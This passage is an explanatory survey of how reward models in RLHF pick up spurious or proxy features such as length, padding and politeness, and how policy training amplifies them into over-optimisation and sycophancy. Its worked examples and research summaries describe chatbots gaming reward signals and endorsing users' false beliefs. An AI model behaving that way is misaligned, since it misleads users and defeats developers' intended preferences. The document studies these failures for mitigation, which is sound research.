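# Spurious and proxy features in reward models: telling intended preferences from surface cues

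## What a reward model is and what its features are

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a chatbot's answer and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the chatbot writes answers, each answer receives a score, and the chatbot is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. A training run needs far more scores than human raters can give, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model on them, and use it to score the chatbot's answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

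A reward model often learns more from those judgements than its developers intended. Raters may prefer answers that are long, neatly laid out or politely worded, and a model trained on their choices can then reward bullet points or a courteous opening even where these do not help the user. Researchers call such properties spurious or proxy features. They have to establish which properties affect the reward, and then decide which of them should.

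### Training a chatbot with a reward model

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing text as a decision problem without a defined reward. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word, which is then added to the text. A program can often check the answer to a sum or a piece of code, but qualities such as helpfulness or how good a summary is are hard to define by a rule, so developers have to infer the reward from data on what people do.

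Those data usually come as preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which answer a rater (a person, or sometimes another language model) preferred. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the chatbot after it has learned to follow instructions. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score.

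To get from choices to scores they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that a rater's choice is a noisy reading of two such strengths. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that the rater prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

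Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, that means reducing the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A is "About eleven minutes, then cool it in cold water." Answer B gives the same advice but adds a cheerful opening and two sentences about how popular eggs are at breakfast. The rater picks B. A half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, which gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(−0.8), or about 0.31, and a loss of about 1.17. The next training step raises B's score and lowers A's. If the scores later reach 0.7 for A and 1.1 for B, the probability rises to 0.60 and the loss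 falls to 0.51. The label doesn't record why the rater chose B. The rater may have liked the tone or taken the extra sentences for thoroughness, and the reward model can base B's 0.4 lead on any property that B has and A lacks.

In the second stage developers train the chatbot, which in this setting has the name "policy", to earn a high reward. The score is most trustworthy for answers that resemble the ones in the preference pairs, and a policy free to write anything would soon leave that territory. So the objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy's own starting point:

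$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it equals the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers the policy itself writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

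Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has already made the policy 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the padded answer B. The penalty on B is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30, which reduces its reward from 1.1 to 0.80. Answer A, still at its original probability, has a reward of 0.70 and no penalty, so training continues to favour B. At $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty would be 0.60, leaving B with 0.50, and training would favour A instead. A small $\beta$ can therefore allow a modest gap in score to produce a large change in behaviour.

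Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's score while independently measured quality falls. Lambert points out that this differs from overfitting because the policy does get better at the task it was given, but the reward no longer matches what the developers wanted.

### Where learned rewards stand in 2026

A learned reward model is now one of several sources of reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, recommends checking answers with a program wherever the task allows it, because such a check takes little compute, gives the same result every time and leaves the policy fewer flaws to exploit. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so learned rewards are still used there.

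Rubric rewards cover part of the ground in between. Developers write, or have a language model write, a list of criteria for a prompt, and a second model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or not. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) the reward is the weighted share of criteria met,

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. A rubric for the egg question might ask for a suitable time (weight 3), a mention of cooling (weight 1) and nothing off the subject (weight 1). Answer A would score 1.0 and answer B 0.8, the reverse of the rater's choice. The cost, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, is that the reward now depends heavily on how good the judge is. A relevance rubric is a different tool despite the name. It is a human-written guideline for deciding whether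 a feature that a reward model has learned should count towards the reward at all.

Some newer reward models are generative, meaning that they write out an assessment before giving scores. NVIDIA's version, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek dropped the conventional single-score reward model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and had the policy itself grade answers, using data built around rubrics. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training with a combination of fixed rules, single-score reward models and generative ones. Its rationale is that single-score models give a steady signal but let the policy exploit superficial patterns, while generative models are noisier but resist this better.

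NVIDIA still used RLHF, with a generative reward model, for *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), released in October. NVIDIA trains its generative reward models to reproduce recorded preference rankings, so the raters' habits can also influence the reward these models give.

### Intended, proxy and spurious features

The intended preference is what the developers want the reward to measure, such as helpfulness. It can differ from what raters chose, as it presumably does in the egg example. A feature is any property that the reward depends on. Many of the suspect features are surface cues, which are properties of wording or layout that can change while the content stays the same, such as bold type, bullet points or stock courtesies. A surface cue can still be worth rewarding, as when numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow.

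Length is the cue that researchers have studied most, and it shows why the definitions can be hard to apply, since a longer answer is only sometimes a better one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing the effect of length from the reward, acknowledges that people often prefer more detailed answers, that detail takes words, and that some users ask for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which reward rises with length while the added text carries information, and in an uncorrected reward model levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On this account, part of the link between length and reward reflects real informativeness, and no correction should remove that part.

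A proxy feature correlates with quality in the training data but stops doing so in other contexts or under optimisation. Length is a clear example. When answers aren't written to be long, the longer one often contains more useful content. Once a policy earns reward for length, it can add words without adding substance, and length then stops correlating with quality as it did in the preference pairs.

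A spurious feature moves the reward although changing it alone would not change how well the response meets the intended preference. The two sentences about breakfast in answer B are a plain case. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) turns the idea into a formal test that its authors call counterfactual invariance. Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been had the suspect factor taken the value $z$. The reward is free of the factor if

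$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For length, that means writing the same answer in 50 words and in 150 and obtaining the same reward both times.

It is hard to compare short and long versions of "the same answer", because another hundred words nearly always add something. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using school mathematics, where a solution can be correct at almost any length. A language model lengthened correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. The test requires only that length not affect the reward when correctness is fixed, so the reward may still depend on length in other cases. A struggling pupil might well prefer the 477-word version, so the test depends on narrowing the intended preference to correctness, which makes it harder to apply to advice or essays.

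*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) raises a more general objection to demanding invariance. It separates features that have no bearing on the correct label from features that the label partly depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks, even though researchers call both spurious. For example, the word "not" in a film review correlates with a bad verdict, so a classifier may rely on it too much, but deleting it can change what the review means. A model should therefore not be invariant to such features. Length in chatbot answers seems to be mostly this kind of feature. A reward model that had to score the 50-word and the 150-word answer equally in every case would give no credit for a needed explanation. It seems most accurate to call length as a whole a proxy feature and to reserve "spurious" for padding, the part of length that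 adds nothing the developers want.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) offers a neater division, which assumes that attributes worth rewarding depend on the question and the answer together, while spurious attributes depend on the answer alone. This works for length, because an answer's word count depends only on the answer, but whether that count suits the request depends on both. It works less well for correct spelling, which also depends on the answer alone but which most developers would want the reward to favour.

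### What the reward depends on and what it should depend on

Researchers can test whether a reward depends on a feature by changing that feature, holding the rest as steady as they can, and comparing the scores. Fein and colleagues did this with five reward models and found that length affected the results in every one, though an older model gave longer solutions higher scores and several newer ones gave them lower scores. Measuring a reward model cannot determine whether its reward should depend on a feature, because that is a judgement about what the chatbot is for.

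Researchers judge whether a correlation is spurious in more than one way, often without saying which they are using. For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) closely read 65 papers that discuss spurious correlations. Very few relied on the statistical definition, a correlation that is not causal. In the others, researchers objected to a correlation on one of four grounds: that it was irrelevant to the task, that it would not hold on new data, that a person doing the same task would not use it, or that it was harmful. Bell and Wang give the example of a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise a metal token technicians place on the patient, because the token's position differed between hospitals. That system fails on all four grounds. A reward model's preference for long answers fails the test of relevance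 wherever the extra words are padding, but it passes the test of human-likeness because the raters share the preference. Two researchers could therefore agree about the data and still disagree about whether to remove that preference.

The statistical definition would fit reward models poorly in any case. The cheerful opening of answer B may have caused the rater to choose it. The opening is spurious only relative to helpfulness, which the preference pair does not record, so analysing the pairs alone cannot expose such a feature. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, reaches a related conclusion from a toy grammar that generates labelled sentences. In that setting, a feature can correlate with the label even though changing the feature would not change the label, and the label can respond to a feature it does not correlate with. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations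 are a real threat requires knowledge of the subject.

Developers sometimes say openly that they want a feature such as length to affect the reward. In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA adjusted the reward for length and added a bonus for concise answers, given only if the answer was good enough. The stated purpose was to shorten responses without losing quality, and so limit the amount of text the model generates. Part of the reason for rewarding brevity was therefore cost, which no rater was asked about.

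### Features of a text and features inside a network

The word "feature" has two uses in this literature, and papers switch between them freely. A feature of a text is something a reader or a short program could find in the response, such as its number of characters. A feature inside a network is a pattern in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses both. One simple correction it tests subtracts a small amount of reward for every character in the response. Its proposed method instead alters between 50 and 5,000 individual neurons inside the reward model for each of five biases.

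An internal feature is often a direction. An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a property of the text may correspond to movement along one line through that space. Fein and colleagues found a direction for verbosity by subtracting the reward model's average activation over the short solutions from its average over the long ones.

The direction may capture more than verbosity. Long solutions also contain more restatement and more connecting phrases, and a difference of averages picks up all of these. Other biases may lie along nearly the same direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which exploits based on length and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) occupied almost the same region of a reward model's activation space, so a detector trained on one also caught the other.

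Finding a direction by subtraction requires knowing in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The reason for wanting one is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. Given an activation $x$, the version in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) computes

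$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}} - \theta), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ has one entry for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature stays at zero unless its input exceeds its own threshold in $\theta$. The second equation rebuilds the activation by adding the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength in $z$. The dictionary in that work has 16,384 entries, about four times the length of the activation vector.

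Training balances two aims. In the standard form the loss is

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so pushes most features to zero. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features per text and a less accurate reconstruction. Designers fix the length of each direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$ because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the directions to match.

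This loss has no term for reward or meaning, and training produces numbered, unnamed features. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and either look for what the passages have in common or have a language model do so. The same method applies to reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) measures which features differ most in activity between chosen and rejected answers, then relies on the judgement of a language model, GPT-4o, to rate each one's relevance to safety.

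A name obtained this way is a hypothesis about the feature. The strongest activations may give a misleading picture of the weaker ones, and the texts may differ in several ways at once. The 1,000 high-reward answers in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* were also longer than the 1,000 low-reward ones, so a feature that separates the two groups could just as easily represent length as good reasoning. Similarly, a feature whose top passages are all long answers with bullet points might respond to the bullets, the length, or step-by-step instructions. Finding out which requires texts that have one of these properties without the others.

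## Theory: how a surface cue enters the reward and how training amplifies it

A surface cue can affect a reward model's score in three ways. Raters may like the cue itself, as the rater in the egg example may have liked the cheerful opening. The cue may accompany quality in the data, as length often does. Or the reward model may rely on the cue because it can't represent what the raters were judging. Training the policy can then turn a small difference in score into a large change in how often the cue appears. Fairly simple math can describe both steps, but it relies on assumptions that real training meets only roughly.

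### How a cue gets weight in the reward

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* how much weight a cue receives once training has fitted the preference data as closely as it can. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They assume that the policy's log-probabilities are, up to a constant, a weighted sum of fixed text features, which makes DPO a logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected answers. Fitting a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features is also such a regression, so the result applies to both.

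Take one quality feature and one cue, each scaled so that the squared difference between the two answers in a pair averages 1. Let $m_q$ and $m_s$ be the chosen answer's average lead over the rejected one in quality and in the cue. Let $\rho$ be the average product of the two differences, which is large when the better answer also tends to have more of the cue. As long as differences in score stay small, the weight on the cue is

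$$w_s = \frac{2\,(m_s - \rho\, m_q)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Moya and colleagues prove that the cue will generally get a non-zero weight if chosen answers lead in it or if it correlates with quality. The exception is when the two terms in the numerator cancel. Suppose that $m_q$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.5, that raters choose on quality alone, and that the cue varies in proportion to quality. Chosen answers then lead in the cue by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, but the cue's weight is zero because the quality feature already accounts for the choices.

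If the raters also like the cue, its lead might be 0.15, and the weight becomes 0.13. If the raters don't care about the cue but the model has no quality feature, the terms in $\rho$ drop out and the weight is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. On this account, a cue's correlation with quality brings it into the reward mainly to the extent that the model represents quality badly. This is probably usual for open-ended answers, since a network can register an answer's length much more easily than the soundness of its advice.

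Stopping early can have a similar effect. At the first training step, each feature gains weight in proportion to its average lead, so even the cue whose weight should end at zero gains some. Later steps remove that weight, but a short run may leave part of it.

The way developers assemble the pairs can also link a cue to the label. If every chosen answer comes from one language model and every rejected answer from another, any verbal habit of the first model predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on such pairs with DPO on pairs drawn from a larger pool of models and ranked by a judge, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality the same. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs ranked as labelled, differed by about 27% between the two settings, and the paper attributes this gap to signals other than the intended preference. The raters'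 condition while labelling can also affect the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a systematic shift in that condition would change the fitted rewards and then the policy.

Moya and colleagues split the trained model's shortfall on new data into an estimation error, which shrinks as more pairs of the same kind are collected, and an error due to the cue's weight, which does not. They propose adding ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue, with the winner chosen at random. The cue does not predict the winner in these pairs, so giving it weight increases the loss.

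They tested this on a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the right choice, while details such as lobby size only correlated with it in the training data. When the researchers reversed that correlation, accuracy fell from 92% to 64%, but only to 87% if the training data included ties. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), reduces the number of ties needed by selecting those on which the model's scores differ most, since training on a tie that the model already scores equally has no effect on the model.

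Outside the invented hotel examples, it is hard to know that two answers are equally good. Commenting on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work, one reader supposes that developers can't observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good on careful inspection. The person replying concedes that training on ties can't take a model beyond that standard, but says it would still reduce the weight the model gives to what looks good at a glance.

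### Cues that are independent of quality

A cue with no relation to quality ought to be harmless, and Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a version of this. Let $R$ be the true quality of an answer and $S_1, \dots, S_k$ a set of cues, each statistically independent of $R$. A linear reward model predicts $R$ from a weighted sum of the cues. Independence makes the covariance of each cue with $R$ zero, so for any weights $\alpha_i$

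$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i S_i,\; R\Big) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathrm{Cov}(S_i, R) = 0.$$

No weighted sum of the irrelevant cues, however many there are, is correlated with quality. The linear predictor with the smallest squared error therefore sets every weight to zero and predicts the average of $R$ for every answer.

The proof assumes exact independence, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge real data rarely provide. For a single cue whose correlation with quality is $c$, the best weight is $c$ times the ratio of the standard deviations of $R$ and $S$, so it is nonzero whenever $c$ is. The cue explains only $c^2$ of the variation in quality, which is 1% for a correlation of 0.1. Gupta and colleagues regard a gain of that size as negligible, which seems fair for one cue. But 25 cues uncorrelated with one another, each with a correlation of 0.1, would together explain 25%, and a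 reward model that used them all would look noticeably more accurate.

Small samples produce such correlations by chance. Among 1,000 irrelevant features measured on 400 answers, about 45 would have a correlation with quality above 0.1 or below −0.1.

The proposition is also limited because it concerns a model fitted to true quality, whereas developers fit reward models to raters' choices. It therefore rules out only cues that are unrelated to quality and do not affect raters' choices.

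Gupta and colleagues also show that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some true reward exists that is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of them. They use this to argue that a language model should write fresh criteria for each prompt. However, the proof shows only that such a reward exists, and this reward need not resemble anything people want from a chatbot.

### How the penalised objective multiplies a small difference

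For a single prompt, dropping $x$ from the notation, the policy chooses probabilities $\pi(y)$ to maximise the penalised objective

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The solution is standard, and Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds the term $\eta\,(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1)$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

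$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \eta = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $\ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) = r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for all answers. Hence

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. It maximizes the objective because the objective for any policy $\pi$ can be rewritten as $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

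For two answers, $Z$ cancels, and training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. In the egg example, the padded answer B had a reward 0.4 higher than A's. At $\beta = 0.1$, B's odds relative to A can grow by a factor of $e^4$, about 55, before the penalty balances the reward. At $\beta = 0.2$, the limit is $e^2$, about 7.4. A policy that had already made B 20 times as likely was below the limit in the first case and well above it in the second.

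A cue that raters barely favour might win 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The cue predicts raters' choices only slightly better than chance, lowering the average loss on those comparisons from 0.693 to 0.688. If the reference model uses the cue in 10% of its answers, the cue's starting odds are 1 to 9, and the optimal policy multiplies them as follows.

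| β | Factor on the odds | Share of answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | about 23,000 | over 99.9% |

Halving $\beta$ squares the factor, so the share can rise from moderate to nearly universal over a narrow range of $\beta$. The share also depends on how often the reference model used the cue. A cue in 0.1% of its answers would reach about 5% at $\beta = 0.05$, and a cue it never used would still not appear.

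The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the 55% exactly, that answers with and without the cue differ in nothing else that affects the reward, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training runs are usually finite and only approximate the optimum, so the table shows the direction and limit of the change but is a poor forecast for any particular run.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy, through best-of-$N$ selection, in which they sample $N$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. If the answers differ only in the cue, the selected answer contains it unless all $N$ samples lack it. A cue present in 10% of samples therefore appears in 34% of selected answers at $N = 4$ and 81% at $N = 16$. Because only the ranking matters, a reward gap of 0.002 would give the same result as a gap of 0.20, though in practice other differences between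 answers would outweigh so small a gap.

### When training makes a chatbot more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same exponential weighting to a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For a prompt that expresses such a belief, let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that endorse it, the rest being corrections. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the endorsing answers and $M_0$ the average over the corrections. Written with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty (they use its inverse), the optimal policy's share of endorsing answers changes by

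$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{Z}.$$

Sycophancy on that prompt therefore increases exactly when $M_1$ exceeds $M_0$. The result holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks, including a surface cue. In the example above, with the reward of cue-free answers set to zero, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (7.4 − 1)/1.64, the same rise of 35 percentage points. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, training has little sycophancy to amplify in a chatbot that almost never endorses the false belief before training.

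When optimisation is weak (large $\beta$), $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is approximately $p(1-p)\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the mean reward gap, the average reward of endorsing answers minus that of corrections. For the 55% cue at $\beta = 1$, this approximation gives a rise of 1.8 points, and the exact figure is 2.0. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 18 points, but the exact figure is 35, so the approximation is then useful only for predicting the direction of the change.

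Under strong optimisation, the mean reward gap can even give the wrong direction of change, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, every endorsing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. The mean gap strongly favours endorsement, and at $\beta = 1$ training increases it. At $\beta = 1/3$, the rare high-reward corrections dominate their group's average ($M_0$ is about 82 and $M_1$ about 20), and training reduces endorsement. Conversely, a few endorsing answers with extremely high rewards can make training increase endorsement even when the mean gap favours correction.

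Shapira and colleagues then trace the mean reward gap to the raters' preferences. For each pairing of an endorsing answer with a correction, let $P$ be the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' preferences correctly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the gap equals the average of $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$ over those pairings.

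That average can be negative even when raters usually prefer endorsement. Suppose 95% of endorsing answers beat corrections 55% of the time, and the other 5% win only 1% of the time, perhaps because they are absurdly obsequious. Endorsing answers still win 52% of comparisons, but their average reward is about 0.04 lower than that of corrections, so an audit that only counted wins would get the sign of the difference wrong.

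If the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, the guarantee weakens quickly. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average fitting error of two percentage points could offset a reward gap of up to 0.22, which is more than a 55% preference produces.

To see whether such gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues collected prompts that contained a mistaken belief or challenged an earlier answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers acknowledge that differences in tone or length may account for part of the gap, because the model received different instructions for each group.

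Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. They ask for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum, subject to its being no more sycophantic than the reference model, and prove that exactly one exists for each prompt. It corresponds to the penalty

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{M_1}{M_0}\Big\}.$$

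If all answers within each group have the same reward, $\lambda$ is the reward gap between the groups. For the 55% cue, $\lambda$ would be 0.20 and would keep the cue at 10%. The correction does not change any sycophancy the reference model already had.

The proof assumes a detector that can tell, during training, which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. A real detector would make mistakes that the policy could learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also require a lot of computation, so they suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief as a practical substitute.

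### Amplification and over-optimisation

A cue can spread without making answers worse. Shapira and colleagues show that, as $1/\beta$ increases, the optimal policy's average for any measurable trait, such as a cue or quality, changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that trait and the reward among the answers that policy writes. A cue therefore spreads when its covariance with the reward is positive, but over-optimisation requires the covariance between quality and the reward to be negative.

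In the 55% cue example, answers with and without the cue are equally good. Raising the share of answers with the cue from 10% to 86% increases the average reward by about 0.15 but does not change quality. The same training may also improve the answers in other ways. A substantive improvement that wins 80% of comparisons has a reward gap of ln 4. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies its odds by about a million, compared with 7.4 for the cue. Gans proves that if the reward exactly equals quality, training can never lower average quality, however small $\beta$ is.

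The cue does harm when it displaces quality. Gans gives an example with three possible answers, where the reward is 0.6 times an answer's quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. The reference model writes a good answer (quality 0.9, spurious score 0.2) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6 and 0.3) 49% of the time, and a poor one (0.4 and the maximum of 1.0) 2% of the time. The poor answer earns 0.30 less reward than the good one for quality but 0.32 more for its spurious score, so its total reward is 0.02 higher. Gans shows that average quality falls towards 0.4 as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the formula for the optimal policy gives the average quality at intermediate values of $\beta$.

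| β | Average reward | Average quality | Share of the poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 100% |

At first, training mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, so quality rises even though the share of the poor answer more than doubles. Once the mediocre answer has almost disappeared, training can raise the reward further only by replacing good answers with poor ones. The reward rises throughout. Stopping at $\beta = 0.05$ would produce a better chatbot, even though the cue had spread. The numbers are invented, so the example shows that a spurious feature can lead to over-optimisation, but not how often it does.

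A cue can also do harm without displacing anything, if it becomes more common than people want. A stock opening that is pleasant in one answer out of ten may be tiresome in nearly nine out of ten. Moya and colleagues find that a learned weight on a cue is harmless, to a first approximation, as long as the cue's average lead in new comparisons stays what it was in training. Training a policy on the reward may well break that condition, because it changes how common the cue is. The original comparisons can't show how tiresome the repetition becomes, because each rater saw only two answers at a time and judged the opening while it was still fairly rare.

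## Evidence from preference data: what human raters' choices reward

A reward model learns to reward a cue partly because chosen answers contain more of it than rejected ones. Researchers can measure this difference in the preference pairs before training a reward model. They label the answers in each pair for some property and check how well it predicts the raters' choices. Deciding which properties to look for is the hard part. Some researchers list them by hand, and others use a sparse autoencoder or a language model to find them.

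### Agreement with the user

An influential early analysis started from a fixed list. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset for which Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features of the text, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A logistic regression then predicted the choice from all 23 at once:

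$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \phi_i \in \{-1, 0, +1\}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ records which answer has more of feature $i$, with 0 for no difference, and $\alpha_i$ is the effect of that feature when the other 22 stay the same.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though its exact rank changed with the set-up. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. That is a small effect, but slightly larger than the one in the earlier calculation, where training could strongly amplify a 55% preference, which is only five points above an even split.

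The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The 23 features therefore contain much of the information available for predicting the choices, although the reward model may rely on different properties to reach similar accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues also tested more directly whether people prefer agreement, using 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers were judging someone else's belief and could not look anything up, so some who chose the agreeing answer probably believed it was correct.

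The 2023 regression did not distinguish sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction for HH-RLHF and two newer datasets, LMArena and Community Alignment. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) contains votes from visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots, and Community Alignment contains choices from annotators in five countries. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In an earlier check, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of examples.

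| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

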